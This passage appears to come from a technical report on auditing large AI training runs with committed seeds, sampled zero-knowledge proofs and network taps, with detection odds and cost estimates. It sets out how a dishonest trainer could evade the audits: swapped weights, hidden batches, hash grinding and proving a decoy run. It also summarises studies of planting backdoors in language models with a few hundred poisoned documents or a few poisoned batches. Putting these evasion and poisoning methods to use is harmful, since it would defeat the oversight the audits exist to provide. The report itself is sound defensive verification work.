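Solving the formula for k gives roughly k = ln(1/P) / f, so catching a violation a tenth as large takes ten times as many checks. The number of checks grows much more slowly as P shrinks. For f = 1 percent, about 460 checks bring the chance of a miss down to 1 in 100, and ten times as many bring it down to 1 in 10²⁰.

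A check can also land on a bad step and fail to notice anything wrong, because it covers only part of the step. If q is the probability that checking a bad step exposes it, the formula becomes

P(miss) = (1 − f · q)ᵏ

### When to reveal the seed

The formula holds only if the trainer can't predict which items the auditor will check. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor therefore commits to a secret seed before the run and reveals it only after signing the last fingerprint, which prevents further changes to the record. A public function then turns the seed into a list of items to prove. If the auditor revealed the seed earlier, the trainer could limit later cheating to items not on the list, or publish a corrected version of a bad step that was on it. Without the commitment, a bribed official could pick steps that the trainer knew to be clean, and nobody else could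 tell.

Cryptographers often derive the random choices from a hash of the finished record instead of the auditor's seed. That would be dangerous here because the trainer could vary some irrelevant detail in the last entry, compute the new hash, and see which steps it selects. If a dishonest record has a 4.3 in 100,000 chance of passing, the trainer would need about 23,000 attempts on average, which a laptop could make in seconds. Liu and Sharma's recorder does use a hash, but it mixes in a secret. They also allow only one attempt for each registered run and treat an aborted run as a failed one.

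A public source that releases an unpredictable number at a set time could replace the auditor's seed, if the rule for using the number is fixed before the run and the record is frozen before the number appears. Several auditors could also commit to separate numbers and combine them. A trainer would then have to corrupt every auditor to learn the seed early.

### The soundness bound, term by term

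Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues bound the probability that the auditor accepts a dishonest record by adding up five sources of error. In the table, T is the number of steps in the run and K is the number the auditor checks. In each checked step, the auditor checks L layers, M operations per layer and n numbers per operation. The fractions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the shares of bad steps in the run, bad layers in a bad step, and wrong numbers in a bad operation.

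| Source of error | How a dishonest record passes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | The trainer opens one commitment to two different values | T · ε(commitment) |
| Sampling within a step | The auditor checks a bad step but picks only correct layers or numbers | K · [(1 − f₂)ᴸ + L · M · (1 − f₃)ⁿ] |
| Sampling of steps | The auditor picks only good steps | (1 − f₁)ᴷ |
| Proof system | The trainer makes a valid-looking proof of a false statement | (1 + K) · ε(proof) |
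| Seed | The trainer predicts the seed, or the auditor changes it | ε(prediction) + ε(change) |

Two small corrections cover the function that turns the seed into a list and the auditor's signature.

The purely cryptographic terms can be extremely small. If the chance of breaking one commitment is 2⁻¹²⁸, the usual standard in cryptography, then the chance of breaking any commitment over 100,000 steps is less than 2⁻¹¹¹. The proof term covers the K step proofs and the one made at the start of the run, and it is similarly small if the software has no flaws. The seed term is negligible as long as nobody leaks the seed.

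Most of the chance of missing cheating comes from checking only a sample of the steps. With the paper's values, the auditor checks 1,000 steps and 1 percent of all steps are bad, so the chance that the sample contains no bad steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 in 100,000.

Checking only some of the layers in each selected step can make the bound useless. Suppose one layer in ten is bad and the auditor checks 50 of the 126 layers. The chance of picking only good layers is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent, but the bound multiplies it by the 1,000 steps checked, which gives about 5. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The auditor can remove this term from the bound by checking all 126 layers in each selected step. By the paper's estimate, a full check of one step costs about 14,000 dollars for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so 1,000 of them cost about 14 million dollars.

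Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a much cheaper mix of checks, for 326,000 dollars: 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of single layers, 100 of chains of six layers, and only ten of full steps. This audit doesn't give the same protection. Suppose the trainer uses a hidden batch in 1 percent of the steps. Almost every calculation in those steps is consistent, because the chips did process the hidden batch. But one calculation between the declared data and the new weights must fail to match, and the trainer can choose which one.

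The ten full checks have about a 10 percent chance of finding such a step. The checks of single layers and six-layer chains add at most 4 or 5 percentage points each, and the checks of single operations add a few more if a step has several thousand operations. Altogether, this audit catches the trainer about one time in five, while the audit with 1,000 full checks almost never misses. The low price in the paper therefore applies to the first audit, and the low error probability to the second.

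### Why "detection-grade"

The standard limit of 2⁻¹²⁸ on the chance of successful cheating, about 3 in 10³⁹, is appropriate when attackers can retry as often as they like with almost no effort. A trainer under audit gets one attempt per run, each attempt takes weeks or months, and failure has consequences. A 4.3 in 100,000 chance of success therefore gives the trainer little reason to cheat, though it would be disastrous in a password system.

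Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their guarantee "detection-grade" because it detects bulk cheating but can't rule out a single well-placed violation. If 1 percent of training steps were bad, about 8,800 full checks would reduce the chance of missing all of them to 2⁻¹²⁸. Those checks would cost around $124 million, more than the assumed training budget of $100 million. If only one step were bad, they would still miss it 91 percent of the time.

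Penalties can make up for some of the violations that spot checks miss. If an auditor catches a violation with probability p, the penalty must exceed (1 − p)/p times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. That means more than the gain itself if p is 50 percent, and more than 99 times the gain if p is 1 percent. But a government that wants a military advantage may not fear any penalty an agreement can impose.

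### Violations that need many steps, and one that doesn't

A trainer who hides an extra 10 percent of computation in ordinary training steps must falsify thousands of them, as in the earlier calculation for hidden data. Checking a modest sample of steps is therefore enough to detect most violations of a compute limit.

The swap described earlier, in which the trainer replaces the weights with another model's during a single step, is an important exception. The two models need the same architecture, but the other one could have taken any amount of computation to train. Generating the initial weights from a public seed doesn't prevent the swap, because it happens later. The paper's analysis of hidden computation considers a larger model, more data and more steps, but not this attack.

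One possible remedy is to make the swap take many steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. In every step, the trainer could prove that a few random weights moved no further than the optimiser allows. If a swap then took at least 1,000 steps, 1,000 full checks would almost certainly find one of them. The present design checks updates only in the selected steps, and the computation needed for these extra proofs would have to be worked out.

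For claims about data, how small a violation matters depends on the rule. A few bad steps hardly matter if the rule limits the share of medical text to 5 percent, but one step is enough to break a ban on particular books or patient records, since a batch of four million tokens has room for about forty books.

Breaking such a rule once need not have a lasting effect on the model's predictions. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 language models with 124 million weights each. For most of them, they replaced one of the 256 rows in one early batch. Fifty steps later, models trained on an inserted passage predicted it measurably better than models that were not, but by the end of training the researchers could no longer detect a difference. The final weights still differed from those of the unaltered run by 44 percent of the distance between runs with different random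 seeds. An auditor could therefore expose the change with a bit-for-bit comparison, but only by repeating the run from before that batch.

This result is reassuring about a stray document, but it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. The inserted passages were not designed to persist, and training continued for more than 9,000 steps afterward, during which their effects could fade.

### How little data a backdoor needs

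Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create this backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, where whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

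Souly and colleagues also tested the number of steps, which matters more to an auditor. They took three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained each on batches of only poisoned texts, which taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches produced a strong backdoor at all three checkpoints. In one case, they used five poisoned batches near the end of the 143,000-step run and then finished the run on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened but still worked some of the time. The model's scores on standard tests barely changed.

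If five of 100,000 training steps were bad, an auditor who fully checked 1,000 steps at random would miss all five 95 percent of the time. To catch at least one with 99 percent probability, the auditor would have to check about 60,000 steps.

Spreading 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps is riskier for the trainer, since 1,000 checks would find at least one of those steps with 92 percent probability. This assumes that each check covers every example in the batch. If a batch has 1,024 examples and the auditor opens only ten, q is about 1 percent and the chance of detection falls to 2.4 percent. Proving that an example belongs to the committed dataset takes only about 1,500 constraints, so each check should cover the whole batch. The proof must also show that the chips used those examples.

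| Violation in a run of 100,000 steps | Bad steps | Chance that 1,000 full checks find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights swapped in from another run | 1 | 1% |
| Backdoor from fully poisoned batches | 5 | 5% |
| Hidden data in 0.1% of steps | 100 | 63% |
| Backdoor from 250 documents, one per batch | 250 | 92% |
| Hidden data in 1% of steps | 1,000 | 99.996% |

Such backdoors may not survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. Those that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training did not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, but 0.1 percent of the pre-training data was poisoned, far more than five batches of a long run. Neither experiment therefore shows that five bad steps can plant a lasting backdoor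 in a large commercial model. A regulator still should not assume this is impossible, because a dishonest trainer can choose when to take the bad steps and can test the finished model before releasing it.

All these figures concern undeclared data, since no spot check can object to poisoned documents in the committed dataset.

### Auditing by time window

An auditor who selects steps after the run can check them only if the trainer still has the data. For a 405-billion-weight model, the trainer has to store 81 terabytes of weights for every 100 steps, plus the optimiser state. Adam usually keeps two 32-bit averages for each weight, which would add about 324 terabytes per 100 steps.

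This is why one variant by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues divides the run into windows, each with its own seed. When a window ends, a signed certificate records its boundaries, its last fingerprint and the deadline for the proofs. The auditor opens the seed only after that.

With windows of 100 steps and one full check in each, a 100,000-step run gets the same 1,000 checks as before. The chance of detection is the same if the bad steps are spread evenly and higher if they are bunched together. A trainer who cheats on every step of a window is certain to be caught. But the original soundness bound doesn't carry over automatically, because the timing rules add new ways for an audit to fail.

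Proof deadlines have to be longer than the windows. At one second per step, a typical pace by the paper's estimate, a window lasts less than two minutes, while a full proof takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips. Once the auditor has revealed the seed, a practical rule might let the trainer delete the window's 99 unselected steps and keep the selected one until its proof is finished. Even if the trainer kept all 1,000 selected steps until the end of the run, their weights would take up 810 terabytes, compared with 81 petabytes for all the steps in the run.

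Liu and Sharma's recorder applies this idea with the shortest possible windows, each one step long. The trainer needs to hold only the most recent data, but the secret that determines the random choices is stored on the trainer's own machines.

In all these schemes, a selected item that the trainer does not open must count as a failure. If the auditor drew a replacement instead, the trainer could claim to have lost the data for every bad step and be certain to pass. Late proofs must also count as failures, and so must abandoning the run after seeing the list of selected items.

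Under the rule, an honest trainer can fail an audit because of unreliable storage. If one stored step in 10,000 is unreadable, an honest trainer has about a 10 percent chance of failing an audit of 1,000 steps. Keeping two independent copies reduces that chance to about 1 in 100,000. The cost of the audit should include the extra storage.

### The smallest violation worth catching

A spot-checking method should come with three numbers: the smallest violation it catches, the probability of catching it, and the cost. These numbers must hold against a trainer who knows the method and chooses where to cheat. At 14,000 dollars per full check, a 99 percent chance of detection in a 100,000-step run costs:

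| Steps checked | Smallest violation caught | Cost of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37,000 steps | $140,000 |
| 500 | 920 steps | $7 million |
| 1,000 | 460 steps | $14 million |
| 60,000 | 5 steps | $840 million |
| 99,000 | 1 step | $1.4 billion |

Proving every step would cost about 1.4 billion dollars, or fourteen times the training budget. This would remove the risk of leaving a bad step unchecked, but each proof would still check only a sample of the numbers within its step. Checking every number in the matrix multiplications of a single step would cost about 3 billion dollars at the same prices.

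It is unclear how few numbers a trainer would have to change to do harm. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open problem and say that their protection against changes to less than 1 percent of the numbers is not "a hard theorem". Answering this would require experiments in which attackers try to plant a backdoor while changing as few numbers as possible.

For ordinary violations of a compute limit, catching 1,000 bad steps in 100,000 with 99 percent probability would be a reasonable target, provided that a separate check rules out swapped weights. For claims that a run contained no hidden data or backdoor, the experiments on Pythia suggest a target of catching five bad steps with the same probability. If proofs may cost at most 1 percent of a 100-million-dollar run, full checks would have to become about 840 times cheaper to meet this second target.

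## Can proofs of the largest runs be made affordable?

Cost estimates for proving a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B range from $326,000 for a mix of checks to $1.4 billion for proving all the steps. These estimates are based on proving speeds that nobody has measured. They also cover only a small part of each batch, so the true cost could be many times higher. Most of the cost comes from reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof, because the known shortcuts for checking matrix products work only when nothing is rounded.

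### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues timed six proof programs and give four reasons why proving a computation takes so much longer than running it. One is the arithmetic. AI chips get their speed from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems use finite-field numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and a single 256-bit multiplication requires many smaller ones. Until very recently, proof programs did not use the tensor cores.

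The witness is also far larger than the model, because a proof must account for every intermediate value and, in training, every gradient. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, but the program allocated 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one LoRA step on it. The step fits on a single 80-gigabyte card only because the program handles one layer at a time and then reuses the memory.

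The trainer must commit to all these values and later open the commitments at points the auditor picks. In one published test, doing this for a list of 268 million numbers took 463 seconds on a server processor. Finally, values that don't fit on the card have to be moved on and off it. In measurements by Xia and colleagues, this took at most 8 percent of the time, but too little memory can also make a proof impossible. Proving a LoRA step for a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

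Their measurements of VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-weight model show how the balance changes with the length of the text:

| Part of the proof | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the commitments to fixed weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening the commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Recomputing the model in the finite field | 1.4 s | 40 s |
| Everything else, largely table lookups | 19 s | 147 s |
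| Total | 38 s | 253 s |

The first row stays constant because the frozen weights are the same regardless of text length. Because they are frozen, the trainer can also commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step. Pre-training doesn't allow this reuse because every weight changes at every step.

### Why one faster part doesn't make a fast proof

If the trainer could open the intermediate values in no time at all, the 2,048-token proof would still take 198 seconds, only 1.28 times faster than before. In general, if a part takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole proof becomes

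1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU program called Chimera, which made sumcheck, a common method for proving long sums, almost eight times faster. The complete proofs became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because the commitments were now the slowest part.

The slowest part also differs between proof systems. Recomputing the model took up to 44 percent of the time in zkLLM, a program that proves a language model's answers, while sumcheck took 80 to 85 percent in another program. Xia and colleagues then made four changes to zkLLM that should have sped it up, but together they only reduced the time for a proof from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the program loaded between stages saved 2.3 seconds, but a different way of opening commitments added 1.3 seconds and another change added 2.2.

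Specialized hardware has the same problem. One reconfigurable chip made commitments up to 264 times faster but a complete proof only 3.85 times faster. Of the twenty hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, all image classifiers. None was built around the table lookups that large language models need. A custom chip could also be obsolete before it ships, because proof systems have moved from 256-bit to much smaller numbers within a few years.

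Using the chips that AI developers already own may be more practical. TensorZKP runs proofs on tensor cores, and its developers report a 36-fold gain over ordinary GPU code. The same gain on a model with 405 billion weights would reduce the cost of proving all 100,000 training steps from $1.4 billion to about $39 million. But TensorZKP uses a different proof system from the one planned for such runs, and its developers report no test on a neural network.

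### Freivalds' test

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, but an auditor can check the result with about 3n². The method is called Freivalds' test, after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. To check a claim that A · B = C, the auditor picks a random column of numbers r and compares A · (B · r) with C · r. For example:

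```
A = | 1  1 |   B = | 256  0 |   C = | 257  1 |   r = | 2 |
    | 0  1 |       |   1  1 |       |   1  1 |       | 5 |

B · r       = (512, 7)
A · (B · r) = (519, 7)
C · r       = (519, 7)
```

The two results match. If the trainer had claimed 260 instead of 257, C · r would be (525, 7) and the test would fail. In a finite field with p elements, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion for the field that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to use.

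Freivalds' test saves a lot of computation on real models. In Llama 3.1 405B, applying the query projection, one of the attention matrices, to 2,048 tokens takes 550 billion multiplications. Checking the result with Freivalds' test takes about 340 million.

Suppose the chips store C in BF16, which rounds 257 to 256. C · r then becomes (517, 7) instead of (519, 7), so the test rejects an honest trainer even though the auditor calculated exactly. Chips that keep running totals in 32 bits make much smaller errors, but the test rejects their results too.

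The auditor could convert every floating-point number into a large whole number and run the test on those. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, these numbers are too big for the field, and splitting them up makes each operation take about 121 times as much work. For the query projection, that would take about six times as much work as checking a sample of 4,605 numbers. It would also give only the exact product, which doesn't determine what the chips should have stored, because they round repeatedly as they add.

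### Proving a copy, or proving the rounding

Most existing systems avoid the problem by proving a whole-number or fixed-point copy of the computation, which allows shortcuts like Freivalds' test. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof for whole-number matrices that would need about 300 million constraints instead of 550 billion for a product the size of the query projection. Part of the proof depends only on the weights, so a company answering many questions with the same model can reuse that part. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) achieves similar growth in proving time for whole networks and also hides the network's structure.

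A proof about a copy is enough for a customer who wants to know whether an answer came from roughly the right model. But a regulator may want to compare the proof with messages recorded on the cluster's network, which contain the numbers as the chips rounded them.

The gap would close if the chips trained the model in whole numbers. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most about 16,000, so a sum of 16,384 such products stays below 270 million and fits, without rounding, in both a 32-bit total and the proof system's field. Nvidia's H100 supports this arithmetic, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely in it. It is not known whether a large model would learn as well this way, and a developer would be unlikely to accept a worse model to get a cheaper proof.

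The best results so far are for inference. The company Attestable reports proving the outputs of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100, with matrix multiplications in 8-bit integers and the other functions in floating point. As noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, Attestable has not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

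The alternative is to write the chips' rounding rules as constraints. An early proposal, *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* (2019), explains that proofs at the time could show that 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642, but not that the result rounds to 2.46.

To prove a floating-point multiplication, the trainer splits each number into a sign, a whole number and a power of two. For example, 3 is 192 × 2⁻⁶ and 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷. One constraint multiplies the whole numbers to get 36,864 and another adds the exponents to get −13, and 36,864 × 2⁻¹³ is 4.5. Rounding takes more work. To show that 257 becomes 256 in BF16, the trainer supplies a quotient and a remainder:

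257 = 2 · 128 + 1

The constraints check that the remainder is 0 or 1. A remainder of 1 means 257 lies exactly halfway between two permitted numbers, and the standard rule then picks the one with the even quotient. Since 128 is even, the result is 2 · 128 = 256. Checks like these require splitting numbers into bits, and each bit needs its own constraint.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 30 to 50 constraints for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for adding the product to a running total, or about 90 together. The total could range from 50 to 150, depending on the implementation. They also assume that the chips round to the nearest value after each addition. Real AI chips add products in chip-specific patterns, so an accurate set of constraints may look quite different.

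### The bill for one step

At 90 constraints per multiplication and addition, checking every number in the query projection would take 5 × 10¹³ constraints for the forward pass alone. The design therefore checks 4,605 numbers in each matrix product. Each sampled number in the forward pass is a sum of 16,384 products. The two matching products in the backward pass have sums of 16,384 and 2,048 terms, so the query projection needs

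4,605 × (16,384 + 16,384 + 2,048) × 90 ≈ 1.44 × 10¹⁰ constraints.

The whole layer adds up as follows:

| Part of one layer, forward and backward | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Query and output projections | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Key and value projections | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Attention, with only 500 numbers checked | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Activation functions | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
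| Total | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |

Proving one training step of a 126-layer model takes 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. If each GPU proves a million constraints per second, 1,024 GPUs need about seven hours. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, that costs about 14,000 dollars. Using 16,384 GPUs would cut the time to about 25 minutes at the same cost.

Proving all 100,000 steps at this price gives the 1.4 billion dollars. The proposed mix of checks is far cheaper:

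| Check | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| One full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| All checks | | | $326,000 |

This is 0.33 percent of the assumed 100-million-dollar training budget, though the mix gives much weaker protection than 1,000 full checks.

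None of the figures that determine the price of a proof comes from a working prover:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix sizes | 126 layers, 16,384 numbers wide | Published design of Llama 3.1 405B |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | 90 | Estimate; plausible range 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million constraints per second per GPU | Assumed from benchmarks of similar programs |
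| Price of a GPU | $2 per hour | Assumed |
| Numbers checked | 4,605 per matrix product, 500 for attention | Chosen |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured training overhead, such as the slowdown from making training repeatable, but they assumed the proving speed, which they concede may be optimistic for floating-point constraints. The zkVM they use as a reference relies on hash-based commitments, and Xia and colleagues found no program using such commitments that can prove a large language model end to end. If the real speed were a tenth of the assumed one, every price in the table of checks would be ten times higher.

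### Two gaps in the budget

The budget seems to leave out most of the constraints needed to tie numbers to their commitments. It includes six Merkle openings for each sampled number. But a sampled number in the query projection depends on 16,384 inputs and 16,384 weights, and the proof must show that all of them are the committed ones. Opening them separately, at 1,500 constraints each, would take 49 million constraints, 33 times as many as the arithmetic.

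The trainer can avoid most of this by hashing whole rows and columns together. If each hash covered eight numbers, the extra computation would be about a fifth of the arithmetic. The forward pass uses the weights by column and the backward pass uses them by row, so the trainer would have to commit to the weights in both arrangements.

The size of the batch matters more. The budget is for 2,048 tokens, while a step in a large run can process millions. This makes little difference in the forward pass, because a sampled number depends on only one token. But the gradient of a weight is a sum over every token in the batch. With four million tokens, each sampled gradient is a sum of four million products instead of 2,048. The same calculation then gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ constraints per step, 60 times the published figure, and a price of more than $800,000.

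An auditor could instead pick one group of 2,048 tokens at random and check its contribution to the gradient, which would bring the price back to around 14,000 dollars. The trainer would have to commit to each group's contribution separately. If the trainer tampered with only one group out of 2,048, this check would miss it 2,047 times out of 2,048, even if the auditor picked the right step. The earlier detection rates for "full" checks at 14,000 dollars therefore hold only for cheating that affects most of the batch.

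### What happened to the factor of 500,000

In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their own overhead, a single-digit percentage, as five orders of magnitude lower, but that figure covers only training overhead and excludes the proofs.

Training on 2,048 tokens takes about six operations per weight per token, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations for a model with 405 billion weights. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would take about 12 seconds. The sampled proof for the same tokens takes 26 million GPU-seconds, roughly two million times as long. For a batch of four million tokens, the ratio falls to about 60,000 because the proof doesn't check most of the numbers in the forward pass.

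Proving a training step still takes far more computation than running it, and the total proving work is low mainly because most of the run is not checked. In the query projection, the auditor checks 4,605 of 33.5 million numbers, which cuts the work by a factor of 7,300. Dedicated constraints for floating-point arithmetic cut it by another factor of 11 compared with running the same arithmetic as ordinary software inside a zkVM. The largest further reduction comes from proving only ten full steps out of 100,000.

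Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking every number in a training step would take 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, which would cost about $3 billion. The matrix sizes they list give a lower figure of 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints for 2,048 tokens, but this would cost about $125 million, which is still far beyond any audit budget.

An auditor who replays a training step needs about as much computing as the original step did. Replay in a sealed facility, the tentative plan A in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, therefore avoids nearly all of the extra computing that a zero-knowledge proof requires. In exchange for that extra computing, the trainer doesn't have to let the data and weights into such a facility.

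### Thirty to fifty constraints

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a target of 30 to 50 constraints for each multiplication and addition, down from about 90. Possible methods include constraints designed for this one operation and tables of permitted results. Since this arithmetic makes up nearly all the budget, reaching the target would lower the price of a 2,048-token step to $4,800–8,000.

That is useful but falls far short of the 840-fold reduction needed to catch five bad steps in 100,000 for 1 percent of the training budget. The target is also uncertain, because it starts from the figure of 90, which is an estimate whose plausible range begins at 50.

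Counting constraints can also mislead, because a designer can reduce the count to 30 by packing more work into each constraint, even if each then takes longer to prove. A better measure is how many floating-point multiplications and additions one GPU can prove per second, including the commitments. The present assumptions imply about 11,000 per second. Success would mean at least 20,000 to 33,000 per second on a named GPU, with results that match the chip's in every bit.

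### A shortcut that tolerates rounding

An algebraic test for floating-point matrices would save much more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect it to cut the main cost by a factor of 10 to 100. It would also check every number in a matrix product, so a trainer could no longer hide a few changed numbers among millions.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano et al., 2025) is the most promising start. In ordinary sumcheck, the trainer proves a long sum in rounds, each of which halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random number, the trainer answers with a short polynomial, and the auditor checks that it agrees exactly with the previous answer. The new version requires agreement only within a small tolerance, so both sides can use rounded arithmetic.

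A cheater can exploit the tolerance in every round to make a large error look slightly smaller. Bitan and colleagues prove that this rarely succeeds if the tolerance is tiny compared with the error the auditor wants to catch. For a sum of a billion products, the tolerance must be 2¹¹¹ times smaller than the error to catch it half the time, and 2²²⁷ times smaller to reduce the chance of a miss to one in a billion. For the 16,384 terms in a typical sum of the 405-billion-weight model, their simplified formula gives a factor of about 2⁶⁷ for a 50 percent chance of detection.

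Those factors amount to 227, 111 or 67 extra binary digits of precision, while a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24. Bitan and colleagues note that two additional 64-bit words can hold 111 digits, which is a modest burden for many calculations. On AI chips, using those extra words would mean giving up the fast low-precision circuits for this part of the proof.

The method also proves something weaker than bit-exact training. The chips' result differs from the exact sum by far more than the tolerance, so the trainer can't prove it directly and would have to prove a more precise sum, then show that the chips' result is close to it. A cheater could still change every number slightly, much as in *Proof-of-Learning*.

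An approximate test of the whole product could still work well alongside exact checks of a sample of its numbers. The approximate test would catch large changes to a few numbers, which a sample usually misses, and the exact checks would catch small changes to many. Small changes to a few numbers would still go undetected. These are probably the hardest to turn into a backdoor, though nobody has shown that they are harmless.

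Bitan and colleagues have not extended their proof to chains of sums like those in a neural network's layers, and they explain why the obvious mathematical tool fails there. They also leave open how to build commitments that stay secure under approximation, and they have not yet implemented the method. A convincing solution would prove a matrix product of realistic size using at most a tenth of the GPU time that sampling needs, and would have a known limit on how much any single number could change without being detected. A proof that no such shortcut exists would also settle the question.

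### Backpropagation in the chips' own arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider proving backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest part of their plan. They aim to do this for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with at least a million weights and gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. They would also accept an explanation of why this is impossible, but would then have to redesign the protocol.

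Their statement that nobody has proved backpropagation for a network of this size is true only of native floating point. Sun and colleagues and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* both proved it in finite-field arithmetic for networks of 10 million weights, and VeriLoRA proved the gradients of small corrections to transformers with up to 13 billion weights. The mathematics of the backward pass is therefore not the obstacle. It consists mostly of matrix products like those in the forward pass.

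The details of the chips are more likely to cause difficulty. For an activation function with 16-bit inputs, a table of 65,536 entries covers every case. But attention also needs exponentials of 32-bit numbers, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, and the constraints must reproduce the chip's approximation of each one. Fast attention programs don't write most of their intermediate results to memory, so the proof has to reconstruct them in the right order.

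The target is small enough to attempt now. For a model with a million weights and a batch of 64 tokens, the forward and backward pass require about 190 million multiplications and additions, excluding attention. If each operation takes 90 constraints and a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, one GPU could prove every operation, without sampling, in about five hours for around 10 dollars.

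A good test would cover the optimiser's update as well as the gradients, run for several consecutive steps, and show that the proof fails when someone changes a single bit. The last check is necessary because the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for their speed tests did not tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone altered the weights.

The same experiment would measure the number of constraints and the proving speed, the two most important assumptions in the 405-billion-weight budget. If the proof took a week instead of five hours, the price of a full check would rise from $14,000 to about $500,000, before allowing for larger batches.

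## How can an auditor tell that the proved run is the one the chips performed?

Everything that goes into a proof of training comes from the trainer. A trainer with 16,000 GPUs could perform a small, legal run on 2,000 of them, prove every step, and train a forbidden model on the other 14,000. It could also compute the legal run on a different cluster and publish the fingerprints on schedule while the declared cluster did something else. The proofs would be valid in both cases, because the legal run did happen. The auditor therefore needs evidence that comes from the machines and that the trainer can't fake. The main proposal is to record the traffic between machines, but even a complete record would leave out the work inside each machine and any cluster the auditor doesn't know about.

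### Two kinds of network anchor

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has two forms of network anchor, and both compute a Merkle root of the messages between machines.

An auditor-owned tap is a passive device that copies the traffic without changing it. The auditor needs to trust only this device and the people who installed it. The trainer takes a bigger risk, since the tap handles the trainer's gradients in readable form. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes putting an optical splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre. The trainer then gets a copy of everything sent to the auditor and can confirm that it contains only the expected hashes.

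An attested network card does the same job from inside the trainer's machines. The card is programmable, but it accepts only firmware signed by its vendor, and it signs its fingerprints with a built-in key. The auditor must trust the vendor, its firmware and its supply chain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see these cards as a stopgap for early adopters and want taps wherever a well-resourced trainer might cheat.

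### Finding one number in the traffic

A tap has to keep up with the cables, so it uses SHA-256, a hash function that ordinary chips compute quickly. The trainer's own Merkle trees use Poseidon, which is slow on ordinary chips but takes only about 75 constraints per use in a proof, compared with 7,500 for SHA-256. A number that crosses a cable therefore appears in two trees, and the proof must show that both contain the same value.

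Suppose a message carries a layer's output as rows of 16,384 two-byte numbers, and the tap hashes it in chunks of 16,384 bytes. The auditor's seed selects row 3, column 5, counting from zero. That number starts at byte

(3 × 16,384 + 5) × 2 = 98,314 = 6 × 16,384 + 10

so it occupies bytes 10 and 11 of chunk 6. The trainer repeats the step, which reproduces the message exactly, and gives the checking program chunk 6 along with the fingerprints that link it to the tap's root. The program confirms the link and compares the two bytes with the number in the trainer's tree.

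Hashing the chunk again inside the proof takes the most computation. For a one-gigabyte message, a check takes about 2 million constraints with 16-kilobyte chunks, 7.6 million with 64-kilobyte chunks and 120 million with one-megabyte chunks. If the auditor checked 4,605 numbers from one message per layer, the computation needed for the proof would increase by 4 percent with 16-kilobyte chunks and 17 percent with 64-kilobyte chunks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect an increase of less than 5 percent, which is realistic only with the smallest of the three chunk sizes.

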